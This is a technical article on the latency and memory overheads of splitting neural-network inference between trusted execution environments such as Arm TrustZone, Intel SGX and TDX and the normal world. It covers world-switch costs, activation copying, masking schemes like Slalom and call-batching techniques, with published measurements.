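# Latency and memory costs of splitting neural network inference between secure and normal worlds

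## What is split, and where the extra time and memory go

Split inference divides a neural network between two environments on a device that the network's owner does not control. Part of the network runs in the secure world, a trusted execution environment (TEE) isolated by hardware so that the device's operating system cannot read its code or data. The rest runs in the normal world, which has the ordinary operating system, most of the memory and usually an accelerator. An accelerator is a processor that speeds up neural network arithmetic, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or a phone's neural processing unit (NPU). Splitting the network makes it harder to copy, but inference takes longer and uses more memory.

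What the owner wants to protect is mostly a large collection of numbers. A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For layer l:

> a(l) = f( w(l) · a(l−1) + b(l) )

Training fixes the weights w and the biases b, which are then the same for every user. The activations a, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, change with every input. Multiplying the activations by the weights is the linear part of the layer and accounts for most of the arithmetic. A common choice for f, the ReLU function, only replaces negative numbers with zero.

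If the whole network runs in the normal world, the device's user can read its weights in memory. Encrypting the model file protects the weights only until the program decrypts them to run the network. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of mobile apps in which 41% of the models were stored unencrypted in the app package.

Moving the whole network into the secure world creates memory and speed problems. On the HiKey960 development board that Sun and colleagues used, trusted applications had 14 MB of memory, while the image classifier AlexNet takes up 242 MB. Low-end microcontrollers have even less secure memory, in the tens of kilobytes, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026). Even when the network fits, it runs up to 50 times slower, as Zhang, Gong and colleagues report in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023).

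Designers keep part of the model shielded in the secure world and run the rest in the normal world, hoping that a thief can do no better than query the model from outside. This often fails. Zhang and colleagues attacked five kinds of split with the help of public pre-trained models, and their stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model. With no shielding, the factor was 4.24. A split can therefore add substantial time and memory use while giving very little protection.

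### Three kinds of secure world

Arm TrustZone is the usual secure world on phones and embedded boards. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), the processor has a secure and a non-secure state, and the system has a physical address space for each. Software in the secure state can reach both secure and non-secure memory, but software in the non-secure state can reach only non-secure memory, so the two sides exchange data there. A controller on the memory bus marks whole regions of memory as secure. A small operating system in the secure world, often the open-source OP-TEE, hosts the trusted applications. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that TrustZone does not encrypt memory and therefore excludes physical attacks on memory from its threat model.

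Intel SGX isolates a smaller unit called an enclave, a protected region inside an ordinary program. The hardware keeps every other program on the machine, including the operating system, out of the enclave. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that on processors of the time, enclave code could not use most operating system services, including device drivers, and the hardware reserved only 128 MB for protected memory. An enclave that needed more had to use paging, which moves encrypted pages between secure and ordinary memory.

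Protected virtual machines isolate much more. Intel's TDX provides a "trust domain", a complete virtual machine running a standard operating system. The processor isolates it from the host's operating system, other virtual machines and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines), and encrypts its memory with hardware-managed keys. Intel designed TDX for cloud servers, so in a split model it suits the server better than a customer's phone. Phones have a counterpart in protected kernel-based virtual machines, which *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists among the places where an on-device model can run. A virtual machine helps more with the memory shortage than with speed. Zhang and colleagues put TDX's encrypted memory at 1 TB but still expect its computation to be much slower than a GPU's.

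### One inference, step by step

*DarkneTZ* (2020) keeps the last layers of an image classifier in TrustZone. An application in the normal world runs layers 1 to *l*. It then puts the activations of layer *l* into a shared buffer in unprotected memory, which both worlds can read, and sends a command to the trusted application.

The command sends the processor into the secure monitor, software that runs at the highest privilege level and handles every change of security state. The two worlds share most of the processor's registers, so the monitor saves the normal world's values, flips the bit that sets the security state, and loads the secure world's values. The trusted application then takes the activations into secure memory, runs the remaining layers, normalises the output and returns the prediction through shared memory. Control returns to the normal world through the monitor. Each move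 between worlds is called a world switch, so a call and its return make two.

VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) note in *Confidential Deep Learning* that the untrusted operating system allocates the shared buffer, and OP-TEE only maps it into the trusted application's address space. An attacker can therefore access any unprotected data in the buffer. This is harmless when *DarkneTZ* passes activations into the secure world, because the normal world computed them itself. A design that sends confidential intermediate results out to the normal world has to disguise them first, which is called masking, and then remove the mask from the results that come back.

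### Where the partition points go

A partition point is a place in the network where execution passes between the secure and normal worlds. Designs differ mainly in how many partition points they have.

*DarkneTZ* cuts the network once and needs two world switches per inference. It shields the last layers because they reveal the most about the training data. In image networks, the early layers usually produce the largest activations, so a late cut also moves fewer bytes. *Serdab* (2020) instead shields the early layers and divides the network's computation across several enclaves.

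Alternation sends the linear operations of every layer outside and keeps the non-linear ones inside. Tramèr and Boneh built the scheme for SGX and a GPU. The enclave adds random numbers r to a layer's input x, and the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W:

> (x + r) · W = x · W + r · W

The enclave then subtracts r · W, which it computed beforehand, to get the true result. This works only for linear operations, so it would fail on ReLU. *Slalom* protects the user's input and checks the GPU's arithmetic, but the host machine can read the weights. Sun and colleagues adapted the layout to hide the weights too. Before shipping the model, they multiply each block of weights by a secret number and add a random block, and the trusted application reverses both steps on the output.

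Alternating between worlds leaves the secure world little to compute. Non-linear operations account for about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, a large image classifier, when it runs on a single processor thread. But alternation adds data transfers and world switches. For VGG16, *Slalom* exchanges more than 50 MB between enclave and GPU per inference, and *ShadowNet* makes 44 world switches for one pass through the 44-layer ResNet-44.

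In a device-server split, the shielded part of the model is on a server. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) decompose a language model's weight matrices so that a trusted server holds a small, valuable portion and the customer's device holds the rest. The two machines exchange layer outputs during inference, with the server's outputs masked. Their definition of an efficient protocol limits the server's computation to a small fraction, say a tenth, of what running the whole model would take. It doesn't limit network time, although they acknowledge that involving two machines in every inference adds latency.

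Some designs fit none of these layouts neatly. One scheme in the survey by Zhang and colleagues shields the 1% of weights with the largest magnitudes, which are scattered through the network, and another shields a randomly chosen fifth of the layers. The layout category is less useful for estimating added time and memory than how often execution crosses between the two worlds and how much data moves with it.

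### The time and memory sums

One sum covers the time that any of these layouts takes:

> total time = normal-world compute + secure-world compute + (number of switches × cost per switch) + (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth) + masking + memory loading or paging + network delay − whatever overlaps

Some terms are zero in some designs. For example, a one-cut split on a phone has no network delay and may need no masking. The switch and the copy are separate terms because a crossing takes time even when it carries almost no data. *MirrorNet* (2023) reports measurements that fit this form, with the time for a crossing between worlds rising linearly with the size of the data sent. The fixed part of that line is the switch time, and the slope is the inverse of the bandwidth.

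VanNostrand and colleagues made a simplified estimate of the extra time for LeNet, a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, on a Raspberry Pi 3. They assumed that every layer runs in the secure world, loaded and decrypted one at a time. The eleven layers require 22 switches, which take 75.1 microseconds each, or 1.65 milliseconds in total. Decrypting 191,790 bytes at 163.7 nanoseconds per byte adds 31.4 milliseconds. Together, these steps add 33.05 milliseconds to the network's running time, which is 8.23 milliseconds in the normal world. The extra time is therefore about four times the original running time.

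The paper gives a decryption time of 163.7 nanoseconds per block but multiplies it by the number of bytes, which is correct only if a block is one byte. With the 16-byte blocks of the common AES cipher, decryption would take about 2 milliseconds, and the extra time would fall from four times the baseline to less than half of it. The estimate also leaves out any slowdown in the arithmetic itself, and it is more useful as an example of how to do the calculation than for its result.

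Measured breakdowns are rarer. Zhang and colleagues timed the parts of TEESlice, their own split system, which joins a public network on a GPU to small private pieces in an SGX enclave:

| Part of the inference | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Private pieces, in the enclave | 40.49% |
| Data transfer between enclave and GPU | 35.61% |
| Non-linear layers, in the enclave | 20.96% |
| Public network, on the GPU | 2.84% |

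A faster GPU would barely speed up this system, because over 60% of the time is spent on secure-world compute and most of the rest on copying data. *Amulet* (2025) reduces both by disguising the whole model in advance, so that only the input and the final output pass between trusted and untrusted memory. This requires extra work on the GPU and extra storage for the disguised model.

Overlap is the term most often missing from simple estimates. A system can fetch and decrypt the weights of later layers while it computes the earlier ones, as Wang and colleagues do for language models. The slower of the two activities then determines how long inference takes, and the other adds little or no time.

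Memory has its own sum, and in the secure world it is a hard limit:

> secure memory needed = weights resident + activations + working buffers + runtime code

Weights usually take up most of the memory. Two fully connected layers of n neurons each have n² weights between them but pass only n activations, so with n = 1,000 and four bytes per number, the weights take 4 MB and the activations 4 KB. The language model Llama-3-8B, in the form that Wang and colleagues ran, needs 8.4 GB, including about 8 GB for weights.

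"Resident" means in memory at the same time. A trusted application can load one layer, run it and discard it. VanNostrand and colleagues propose loading only s neurons of a layer at a time, which cuts the weights in memory from n² to s × n. Both methods save memory but add loading and decryption time to the total.

Buffers and code also take up memory. *DarkneTZ* had 16 MiB of secure memory, of which the TEE's own runtime took 2 MiB, and it needed another 2 MiB of normal-world memory for the shared buffer. *ShadowNet* saves space by reusing two large buffers across all layers instead of giving each layer its own. On a microcontroller, code size also matters because even a small shielded part needs a full inference engine alongside it.

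### Baselines and measures

Saying that a split system is "three times slower" or "ten times faster" means little without a baseline. Three baselines are common: the unprotected model with an accelerator, the unprotected model on the ordinary processor (CPU), and the fully shielded model. The results for TEESlice on one image-recognition task, measured in images per second on a desktop computer with SGX and a GPU, show how far apart these baselines can be.

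| Model | Fully shielded | Split | Unprotected, on GPU | Split against fully shielded | Split against unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.56 | 44.67 | 495.27 | 6.8 times faster | 11.1 times slower |
| ResNet18 | 7.67 | 63.81 | 288.56 | 8.3 times faster | 4.5 times slower |
| VGG16 | 1.55 | 72.80 | 103.10 | 47 times faster | 1.4 times slower |

The relative slowdown also depends on whether the model runs on a CPU or an accelerator. *ShadowNet* raised the inference time of MobileNets, a compact classifier for phones, from 155 to 439 milliseconds on the CPU, an increase of 183%. With the board's GPU, the split version still took 401 milliseconds. The GPU runs unprotected models about twice as fast as the CPU, so the split version takes roughly five times as long as the unprotected model on the GPU.

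Wang and colleagues protect an entire language model and report its time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. This delay is 76.1% to 90.9% shorter than in a plain secure-world version without an NPU, and 5.2% to 28.3% longer than in an unprotected version. The unprotected version used the same overlapped loading of weights. If its weights had already been in memory, it would presumably have started answering sooner, and the measured overhead would have been larger.

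Papers also express overhead in different units. *Amulet* gives the ratio of protected to unprotected time, while *ShadowNet* gives the percentage added. *ShadowNet*'s worst case, a 221% increase for ResNet-44, is a ratio of 3.21.

"Time" can mean latency, the wait for one result, or throughput, the number of results per second. Zhang and colleagues calculate throughput by dividing one second by the average latency, so their throughput figures add nothing to their latency figures. That calculation does not work for a pipeline, which processes several inputs at once. If two enclaves each spend two seconds on their half of a network, as they might in a *Serdab*-style design, each video frame takes four seconds to pass through, but a finished frame emerges every two seconds.

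*DarkneTZ* reports CPU time, which counts only the time the processor spends executing the program's instructions. It excludes waiting for storage and other input and output, and it can exceed elapsed time when several cores run at once. A small rise in CPU time therefore suggests little extra battery use, but the user's wait could still grow considerably.

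## The cost of each switch between worlds

Most published figures for the fixed overhead of a call into the secure world and back lie between about 2 and 160 microseconds, but a few exceed a millisecond. Some of that spread comes from the hardware, but much of it comes from where each measurement starts and ends. Interpreting a figure therefore requires knowing which steps of the call it includes.

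### A call into TrustZone

A program in the normal world first opens a session with the trusted application. It can then send any number of commands through that session. Amacher and Schiavoni (2019), in *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone*, describe how a command travels when the secure world runs OP-TEE:

1. The program gives a client library the number of the command and its parameters.
2. The library passes them to a driver in the operating system's kernel, because only kernel code may execute the secure monitor call, the instruction that leaves the normal world.
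3. The secure monitor switches the processor core to the secure world.
4. OP-TEE's own kernel takes over and starts the trusted application on the same processor core.
5. The trusted application does its work, and control returns by the same route.

The switch in step 3 resets registers, swaps cache content and clears half-finished instructions from the processor's pipeline. VanNostrand and colleagues note that the client library and the secure operating system also add time.

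One command can also cause switches beyond those that start and end it. OP-TEE stays small by leaving jobs such as reading files to the normal world's operating system. When a trusted application reads encrypted weights from storage, execution therefore has to switch to the normal world and back in the middle of the command.

Two teams timed the route between worlds on a Raspberry Pi 3. *REZONE* (Cerdeira, Martins and colleagues, 2022) timed part of it on NXP's i.MX 8MQuad board. Both boards have Arm Cortex-A53 cores.

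| Source | Board | What the time covers | Microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanNostrand and colleagues, 2019 | Raspberry Pi 3 | Average switch, with library and OP-TEE code | 75.1 |
| Amacher and Schiavoni, 2019 | Raspberry Pi 3 | Program to trusted application | 110 |
| Amacher and Schiavoni, 2019 | Raspberry Pi 3 | Trusted application back to program | 47 |
| Cerdeira and colleagues, 2022 | i.MX 8MQuad | Normal world to OP-TEE's first instruction | 5.7 |
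| Cerdeira and colleagues, 2022 | i.MX 8MQuad | The same, with ReZone's added protection | 72.5 |

The two Raspberry Pi results agree closely once the 110 and 47 microseconds are averaged. The mean is 78.5 microseconds per switch, within 5% of the figure from VanNostrand and colleagues. Some of that time was spent on the measurement itself, because reading the clock from inside the secure world required an extra world switch.

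In another test by Amacher and Schiavoni, calling an empty function in a trusted application that was already loaded took 1.31 milliseconds, about eight times the combined time for switching in both directions. The difference may arise because the test also included opening the session. If it did not, a TrustZone call can take far longer than the table suggests.

The 5.7-microsecond figure excludes the return and all work done by OP-TEE and the trusted application. The 75.1-microsecond figure is about thirteen times as large, which suggests that most of the time on these boards is spent in software rather than on the change of security state, although clock speeds and software versions may also have differed.

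ReZone limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over the secure operating system. At each entry, it clears the processor's caches and has a separate microcontroller change the memory permissions, and it runs some of its code with the caches off. These steps raise the entry time to 72.5 microseconds. Complete calls slowed down much less because the rest of their work stayed the same. The three library functions that enter the secure world took 2.25 to 4.79 times as long as before.

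Other Arm designs switch in far fewer cycles. On a 40 MHz microcontroller with TrustZone, a minimal kernel can swap one isolated program for another in 215 cycles, which still takes 5.4 microseconds because the clock is slow. The swap involves no client library, driver or trusted application, so it is not comparable with a full OP-TEE call.

*NanoZone* (2025) creates isolated zones with Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture. Its lightweight switch takes 74 cycles, but a switch through privileged software takes more than 6,100. With 224 zones, 96.5% of switches were lightweight, but the few privileged ones raised the average to 303 cycles.

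### A call into SGX

An SGX call begins in wrapper code from Intel's development kit. The wrapper looks up the enclave, takes a lock, finds a free thread slot, saves the state of the processor's vector unit and checks for floating-point errors (Weisse, Bertacco and Austin, 2017, *Regaining Lost Cycles with HotCalls*). Then it executes EENTER, the instruction that enters the enclave.

The EENTER instruction switches off debugging and tracing, checks the enclave's control records, saves the program's registers and loads the enclave's. The checks may need scattered reads from encrypted memory, which are slow if the records are not in the processor's cache. Code inside the enclave then finds and runs the requested function, and EEXIT returns control to the program outside.

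In *sgx-perf*, Weichbrodt, Aublin and Kapitza (2018) timed the hardware instructions without the wrapper. *The Road to Trust* (2024) gives a figure for a more recent server processor. All times below are for a round trip that does no useful work.

| Source | Processor | What the time covers | Cycles | Microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisse and colleagues, 2017 | Core i7-6700K | Whole call, warm cache | 8,640 | 2.2 |
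| Weisse and colleagues, 2017 | Core i7-6700K | Whole call, cold cache | 14,170 | 3.5 |
| Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2018 | Xeon E3-1230 v5 | EENTER and EEXIT only, unpatched | 5,850 | 2.1 |
| Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2018 | Xeon E3-1230 v5 | The same, after the Spectre patches | 10,170 | 3.9 |
| Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2018 | Xeon E3-1230 v5 | The same, after the Foreshadow patch as well | 13,100 | 4.9 |
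| *The Road to Trust*, 2024 | Xeon Platinum 8369B | Whole call | 10,988 | 4.1 |

Comparing the two unpatched, warm-cache figures suggests that the wrapper accounts for about a third of a call's time. Spectre and Foreshadow are attacks that exploit instructions the processor executes speculatively, before it knows whether it needs them. The patches against them more than doubled the time spent in hardware, so the 2017 figures are too low for a patched processor of that age. The newer Xeon is faster, probably because it needs fewer of these patches.

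The cold-cache figure is usually safer for planning split inference, because a layer that runs on the same processor between two calls can push megabytes of weights and activations through the cache and displace the enclave's records.

A switch also slows the work that follows it. According to Technion's *Exitless system calls for SGX enclaves*, every transition empties the processor's store of recent address translations, and code outside the enclave displaces the enclave's data from the cache. Rebuilding the translations made a program that follows linked lists up to six times slower. *Eleos* (Orenbach, Minkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a slowdown of 1.5 to 5 times after exits.

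Neural network layers mostly read their weights in order, so they probably slow down less than linked lists do. Any remaining slowdown will appear in a breakdown of inference time as longer computation time, not switching time.

### Leaving a protected virtual machine

Exiting a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX takes more steps than exiting an ordinary one. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that every exit goes first to the TDX Module, trusted software between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. The module sends an exception back into the virtual machine, whose kernel then prepares the minimum set of values needed to handle the exit and calls the module again. Weisse and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1,300 cycles for an ordinary call to a hypervisor. The extra steps should make a TDX exit noticeably slower than that.

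*The Road to Trust* describes SGX-style enclaves inside an AMD protected virtual machine, running on an EPYC 7543 server processor. Switching from one of the virtual machine's privilege levels to another and back takes about 19,400 cycles, because the host's hypervisor has to carry out each change. A complete enclave call takes 33,584 cycles, or 12 microseconds, which is about three times as many cycles as on the Intel chip. Unoptimised monitor code accounts for roughly 9,000 of those cycles. An earlier design that relied on communication between separate virtual machines needed about 1,500 microseconds per call.

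### When switches matter

How much the switches slow inference depends on the number of calls and on how long the network takes without them. The following table shows the added time as a share of three running times, for a split that calls the secure world 50 times per inference.

| One call and return | 50 calls | 5 ms network | 50 ms network | 500 ms network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, unpatched, warm cache: 2.2 µs | 0.11 ms | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
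| SGX instructions, patched: 4.9 µs | 0.25 ms | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Enclave in an AMD virtual machine: 12 µs | 0.6 ms | 12% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| OP-TEE on a Raspberry Pi 3: 157 µs | 7.9 ms | 157% | 16% | 1.6% |

Switching between worlds adds a lot of overhead when a network has many tiny layers that each need their own call, but the overhead is almost negligible when the layers are large. A language model falls in between because it repeats its switches for every token it produces.

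LeNet, the small digit recogniser in the estimate by VanNostrand and colleagues, is close to the worst case for switching overhead. Its eleven layers take 8.23 milliseconds in the normal world, or about 0.75 milliseconds each. A call and return adds 0.15 milliseconds per layer, which lengthens inference by 20%, not counting decryption.

How much of the added time comes from switches depends on whether the decryption time of 163.7 nanoseconds applies to one byte or to a longer block, whose size the paper doesn't give. If it applies to one byte, switches account for 5% of the 33.05 milliseconds added. If it applies to a 16-byte block, the total added time falls to 3.61 milliseconds, and switches account for 46% of it.

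The smaller total fits the decryption speed better. At the Raspberry Pi's top speed of 1.2 GHz, 163.7 nanoseconds is 196 cycles. Orenbach and colleagues report that an SGX server decrypts 32 bytes in 150 cycles, which is under 5 cycles per byte. If the 196 cycles cover a 16-byte block, the Raspberry Pi needs about 12 cycles per byte, which is plausible for a slower machine. If they cover only one byte, it is about forty times slower than the server. This doesn't prove that the block was 16 bytes, but the published total is probably much too high.

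One call could have loaded and run all eleven LeNet layers with two switches, which take 0.15 milliseconds in total, instead of 22. The whole model takes up less than 0.2 MB, and trusted applications had about 7 MB of secure memory in that version of OP-TEE. Loading layer by layer makes sense only for models that do not fit in secure memory.

In larger systems, switches account for very little of the slowdown. *ShadowNet* added 284 milliseconds to MobileNets running on the processor. Even at the Raspberry Pi's 75.1 microseconds per switch, it would take almost 3,800 switches to add that much time, and MobileNets has only a few dozen layers. TEESlice takes 13.7 milliseconds to classify an image with VGG16. If it called its enclave once for each of the network's 16 main layers, at 4.9 microseconds per call, the switches would take 0.6% of that time.

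### Calls that avoid the switch

A program can pass work to an enclave without switching worlds if a thread is already waiting on the other side. HotCalls, a scheme built by Weisse and colleagues, does this through a small area of unencrypted memory that both sides can read. The caller first takes a spin lock, which a thread acquires by trying repeatedly instead of going to sleep. It then writes down which function to run and where the data is, sets a "go" flag and releases the lock. The waiting thread keeps checking the flag and, once it is set, runs the function and marks the job as done.

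More than 78% of these calls took under 620 cycles, about 0.16 microseconds at 4 GHz, and nearly all the rest took under 1,400. The method works in both directions. Weisse and colleagues argue that it is no less secure than the standard SGX call, which also passes parameters through unprotected memory and relies on the same checks.

HotCalls require a logical processor core that does nothing but check the flag. The waiting thread can sleep after a quiet period, but the next caller then has to wake it. Weisse and colleagues suggest comparing HotCalls with using the core for an ordinary extra worker thread. That thread could at most double a program's throughput, so HotCalls are the better choice only if they more than double it.

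The HotCalls test programs were servers. One of them, the database memcached, made about 200,000 calls a second inside an enclave and used 42% of a core for switching. HotCalls raised its throughput from 66,500 to 162,000 requests per second. The VGG16 split described above would make fewer than 1,200 calls a second, which at 8,640 cycles each would use about 0.25% of the same core.

For a network that runs on the processor, reserving a core for polling can easily lose more time than it saves. Suppose inference takes 100 milliseconds when the layers keep all four cores busy. With one core reserved, it takes about 133 milliseconds. Each HotCall saves about 2 microseconds, so the network would have to make more than 16,000 calls per inference to make up the lost time. If a GPU does most of the work and processor cores are idle, the loss is much smaller, though polling still uses power.

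*Eleos* has a similar mechanism for work that an enclave needs done outside, such as sending data over the network. The enclave puts a request in a job queue in ordinary memory and keeps checking for the answer. A pool of threads outside the enclave takes requests from the queue and writes back the results. *Eleos* notes that because the enclave never exits, it also keeps its address translations and avoids the slowdown that follows an exit. Several enclave threads can share the pool, but the pool's threads also need processor time. Intel later added optional calls of this kind to its development kit.

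The idea transfers less easily to TrustZone. Each core switches worlds separately, so a thread waiting in the secure world would keep one core there. Amacher and Schiavoni saw an extreme version of this problem when trusted applications occupied every core of their Raspberry Pi. Programs in the normal world, including the temperature-recording script, hardly ran.

### Fewer and longer calls

Making fewer calls requires no spare core. Weichbrodt and colleagues advise programmers to avoid any call whose useful work takes less time than the transition. In a cryptography library they studied, one function made up 99.5% of the calls into the enclave and ran for only 3 microseconds on average. Moving the code that called it into the enclave made signing 2.16 times faster, and 2.87 times faster on a fully patched processor. In a database, merging two operations that always ran one after the other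 raised throughput by 33%.

Batching also reduces switching overhead on TrustZone. Cerdeira and colleagues rewrote an encryption test to send its operations in batches, which cut the number of calls from 3,884 to 96. With ReZone's slow switches, the original test took 3.65 times as long as on the standard system, while the batched version took 1.09 times as long.

A split network can batch its inputs by sending the activations of several images in one call. Batching suits a stored photo collection better than a live camera, because at 30 frames per second the first frame in a batch of eight waits 233 milliseconds for the last. On the Raspberry Pi, with 50 calls per inference, batching would save each frame about 7 milliseconds of switching but would need a shared buffer eight times as large.

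Fusing adjacent shielded layers avoids the wait for a switch between them. One call runs the layers one after another and keeps the intermediate activations in secure memory. *DarkneTZ* does this with all of its shielded layers. The secure world must then either hold the weights of every layer in the group at once or load each layer's weights in turn during the call.

Designers can go further and pull an unshielded layer into the secure world because it sits between two shielded ones. This removes one exit and one return, but the layer now runs more slowly. If it takes time t in the normal world and s times as long in the secure world, the move saves switching time only when

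> (s − 1) × t < cost of one exit and return

On the Raspberry Pi, a round trip takes 157 microseconds. If the secure world is half as fast as the normal one, a layer is worth moving into it only if the layer takes less than 157 microseconds in the normal world. If the secure world is fifty times slower, the limit drops to about 3 microseconds. Avoiding copying raises these limits somewhat, but only very small layers are worth moving when the secure world is that slow. ASGARD, which protects models in a virtual machine on the device, also groups operations to reduce exits.

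Designs that alternate between worlds have less room to combine calls, because each non-linear function has to finish in the enclave before the next linear operation can begin outside. One call can handle all the steps between two linear operations, such as ReLU and pooling (which shrinks the activations), but a network with 50 linear operations in sequence still needs about 50 exchanges per inference.

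## Copying and masking data at the boundary

Every exchange between the two worlds carries an activation, and moving a large activation takes far longer than the switch that goes with it. In an image network, an activation is a stack of grids called channels, each recording where one learned pattern appears in the picture. Its size is

> activation size = height × width × channels × bytes per value

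VGG16 takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer is a convolution, a linear operation that slides small blocks of weights, called kernels, across the input and produces one channel per kernel. The layer has 64 kernels and keeps the height and width. At four bytes (32 bits) per value, its output is 224 × 224 × 64 × 4 = 12,845,056 bytes, or about 12.8 MB. Pooling layers later halve the height and width five times.

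| Point in VGG16 | Height × width × channels | Size at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 0.6 MB |
| After the first convolution | 224 × 224 × 64 | 12.8 MB |
| After the first pooling layer | 112 × 112 × 64 | 3.2 MB |
| After the second pooling layer | 56 × 56 × 128 | 1.6 MB |
| After the third pooling layer | 28 × 28 × 256 | 0.8 MB |
| After the fourth pooling layer | 14 × 14 × 512 | 0.4 MB |
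| After the last pooling layer | 7 × 7 × 512 | 0.1 MB |

The same switch therefore carries 128 times as much data after the first convolution as after the last pooling layer. Moving a partition point from just before a pooling layer to just after it cuts the data to a quarter, and using 16-bit values also halves the amount of data.

The shared buffer also limits the size of each transfer. DarkneTZ's 2 MiB buffer can hold VGG16's activations after the second pooling layer but not after the first. The 12.8 MB activation would have to cross in seven pieces, each with its own call. Sun and colleagues raised their shared memory from 2 MB to 8 MB for ShadowNet, probably because MobileNets, one of their test networks, produces activations of up to 3.2 MB at its usual input size.

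### The path of a copy

A GPU in the normal world cannot read secure memory. In a design that alternates between worlds, an activation therefore takes a long route:

1. The trusted application masks the activation and puts the result in the shared buffer.
2. The inference software in the normal world copies it into its own working memory.
3. The driver passes it to the GPU. A desktop graphics card has its own memory, so the data crosses the PCIe bus that connects the card to the processor.
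4. The GPU computes the linear layer, and the output travels back to the shared buffer.
5. The trusted application removes the mask and keeps the result in secure memory.

Careful programming can remove some of these copies. Masking has to write its result somewhere, so it can write straight into the shared buffer, and the inference software can use that buffer as the layer's input instead of making its own copy. A phone's GPU usually shares memory chips with the processor, so the driver may only need to make the buffer visible to the GPU. The trusted application can also unmask directly from the buffer, but it must read each value only once because the normal world could change a value between reads.

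The PCIe transfer to a desktop card is unavoidable, and protected virtual machines often need an extra copy through a "bounce buffer" that devices can access. Some server GPUs have their own hardware protection and can run the whole model. On these GPUs, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), encrypted transfers between the processor and GPU cause most of the remaining overhead.

For a single image, copying and computing mostly happen one after the other, because each layer needs the previous layer's result. The secure world can still fetch masks for the next layer while the GPU is busy, since masks don't depend on the input. It can also process one image while the GPU works on another, which raises throughput but doesn't reduce the latency of either image.

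Tramèr and Boneh count 9.1 million input values and 13.6 million output values across VGG16's 16 linear layers. At four bytes per value, a masked inference sends 36.4 MB to the GPU and brings 54.4 MB back, about 91 MB in total. Their figure of "over 50MB" matches the outputs alone, which are the only data that must cross when the enclave checks the GPU's work without hiding the input.

At an assumed 10 GB per second, copying 91 MB takes about 9 milliseconds, and each redundant copy adds about 9 more. By comparison, sixteen calls into a patched SGX enclave, at 4.9 microseconds each, take less than 0.1 milliseconds in total.

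Measurements also show that copying takes a large share of the time. Data transfer accounted for 36% in TEESlice. In *Phantom*, a system that disguises model weights, it accounted for 50% to 60% of execution time with SGX 2.0, the newer version of Intel's enclaves, according to a poster on the system. The poster attributes this to a shift in the bottleneck from computation inside the enclave to data transfer.

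### Masking with one-time random numbers

Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom scheme adds a random vector r to each linear layer's input before the GPU multiplies it by the weights W, and later subtracts r · W from the result.

Before any input arrives, the enclave generates a separate mask r for each linear layer, computes the unmasking values r · W, encrypts them and stores them in ordinary memory or on disk.

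The enclave can use each mask r only once. If it masked two inputs with the same r, anyone watching the GPU could subtract one masked input from the other and learn the exact difference between the original inputs.

Masking an ordinary decimal input x by adding a random number r hides x imperfectly, because a very large sum suggests a large input, and rounding can destroy small digits. Slalom therefore multiplies inputs and weights by 2⁸, rounds them to integers and computes in a finite field, the integers from 0 to p − 1 with results wrapping around at p = 2²⁴ − 3. The sum x + r is then equally likely to be any value in the field, whatever x is.

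The rounding reduces VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.0% to 70.6%. The GPU also has to use 64-bit numbers, because 32-bit numbers can't hold products in the field exactly. This has little effect on total speed, since the GPU accounts for at most 10% of Slalom's running time.

Storage is a bigger problem. The enclave can regenerate r from a short seed, but it needs one stored unmasking value for every output value. For VGG16, these values take up 54 MB per inference, so preparing for a thousand images requires 54 GB. Tramèr and Boneh note that the enclave needs either plenty of memory or a fast solid-state drive to load the values in time.

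In tests, Slalom ran on a desktop with a Core i7-6700 processor and an Nvidia TITAN XP GPU, using one processor thread for the enclave. With privacy alone, VGG16 reached 13.0 times the throughput it had when running wholly inside the enclave. Adding a check on the GPU's answers reduced this to 10.7 times.

The check uses a secret random vector s. For a layer with weights W, the enclave computes t = W · s in advance. If the GPU returns the correct output y = x · W, then

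> y · s = x · t

Both sides need only one multiplication per value, far fewer than the layer requires. The enclave repeats the check with a second secret vector, and the chance that a wrong answer goes undetected in a 50-layer network is less than one in 22 billion.

The precomputed check also saves memory because the enclave stores the vector t, which has only as many values as the layer has inputs, instead of the weights. VGG16's footprint in the enclave falls from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits within the 128 MB that SGX reserved at the time.

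Part of Slalom's advantage comes from a weak baseline, because a 550 MB network doesn't fit in the enclave and has to use slow paging. When Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor outside SGX, the gain for VGG16 with privacy fell to 8.1 times. An unprotected GPU had more than 50 times the enclave's throughput, so even at 13.0 times the baseline, Slalom runs at roughly a quarter of the GPU's speed or less.

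The gain also depends on how much arithmetic the GPU does for each value that crosses the boundary. A convolution with 3 × 3 kernels and 256 input channels needs 9 × 256 = 2,304 multiplications per output value. MobileNet relies heavily on depthwise convolutions, which handle each channel separately and need only 9 multiplications per output value. Masking, copying and unmasking a value can easily take longer than that. A MobileNet variant with fewer non-linear steps, and so fewer exchanges, had a gain of 5.0 times with privacy alone and 4.1 times with the check.

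These results exclude the time to prepare the unmasking values. Computing r · W takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself and must be repeated for every inference. Linear operations make up about 98.5% of VGG16's computation, so if the enclave prepares its own values, preparation takes nearly as long as the fully shielded baseline. The online part adds a thirteenth of the baseline's time, bringing the total to about 6% more than the baseline. Batching the preparation might reduce this, but an enclave under constant load would gain little or nothing from the method. Tramèr and Boneh therefore recommend it for inputs that arrive irregularly and need quick answers.

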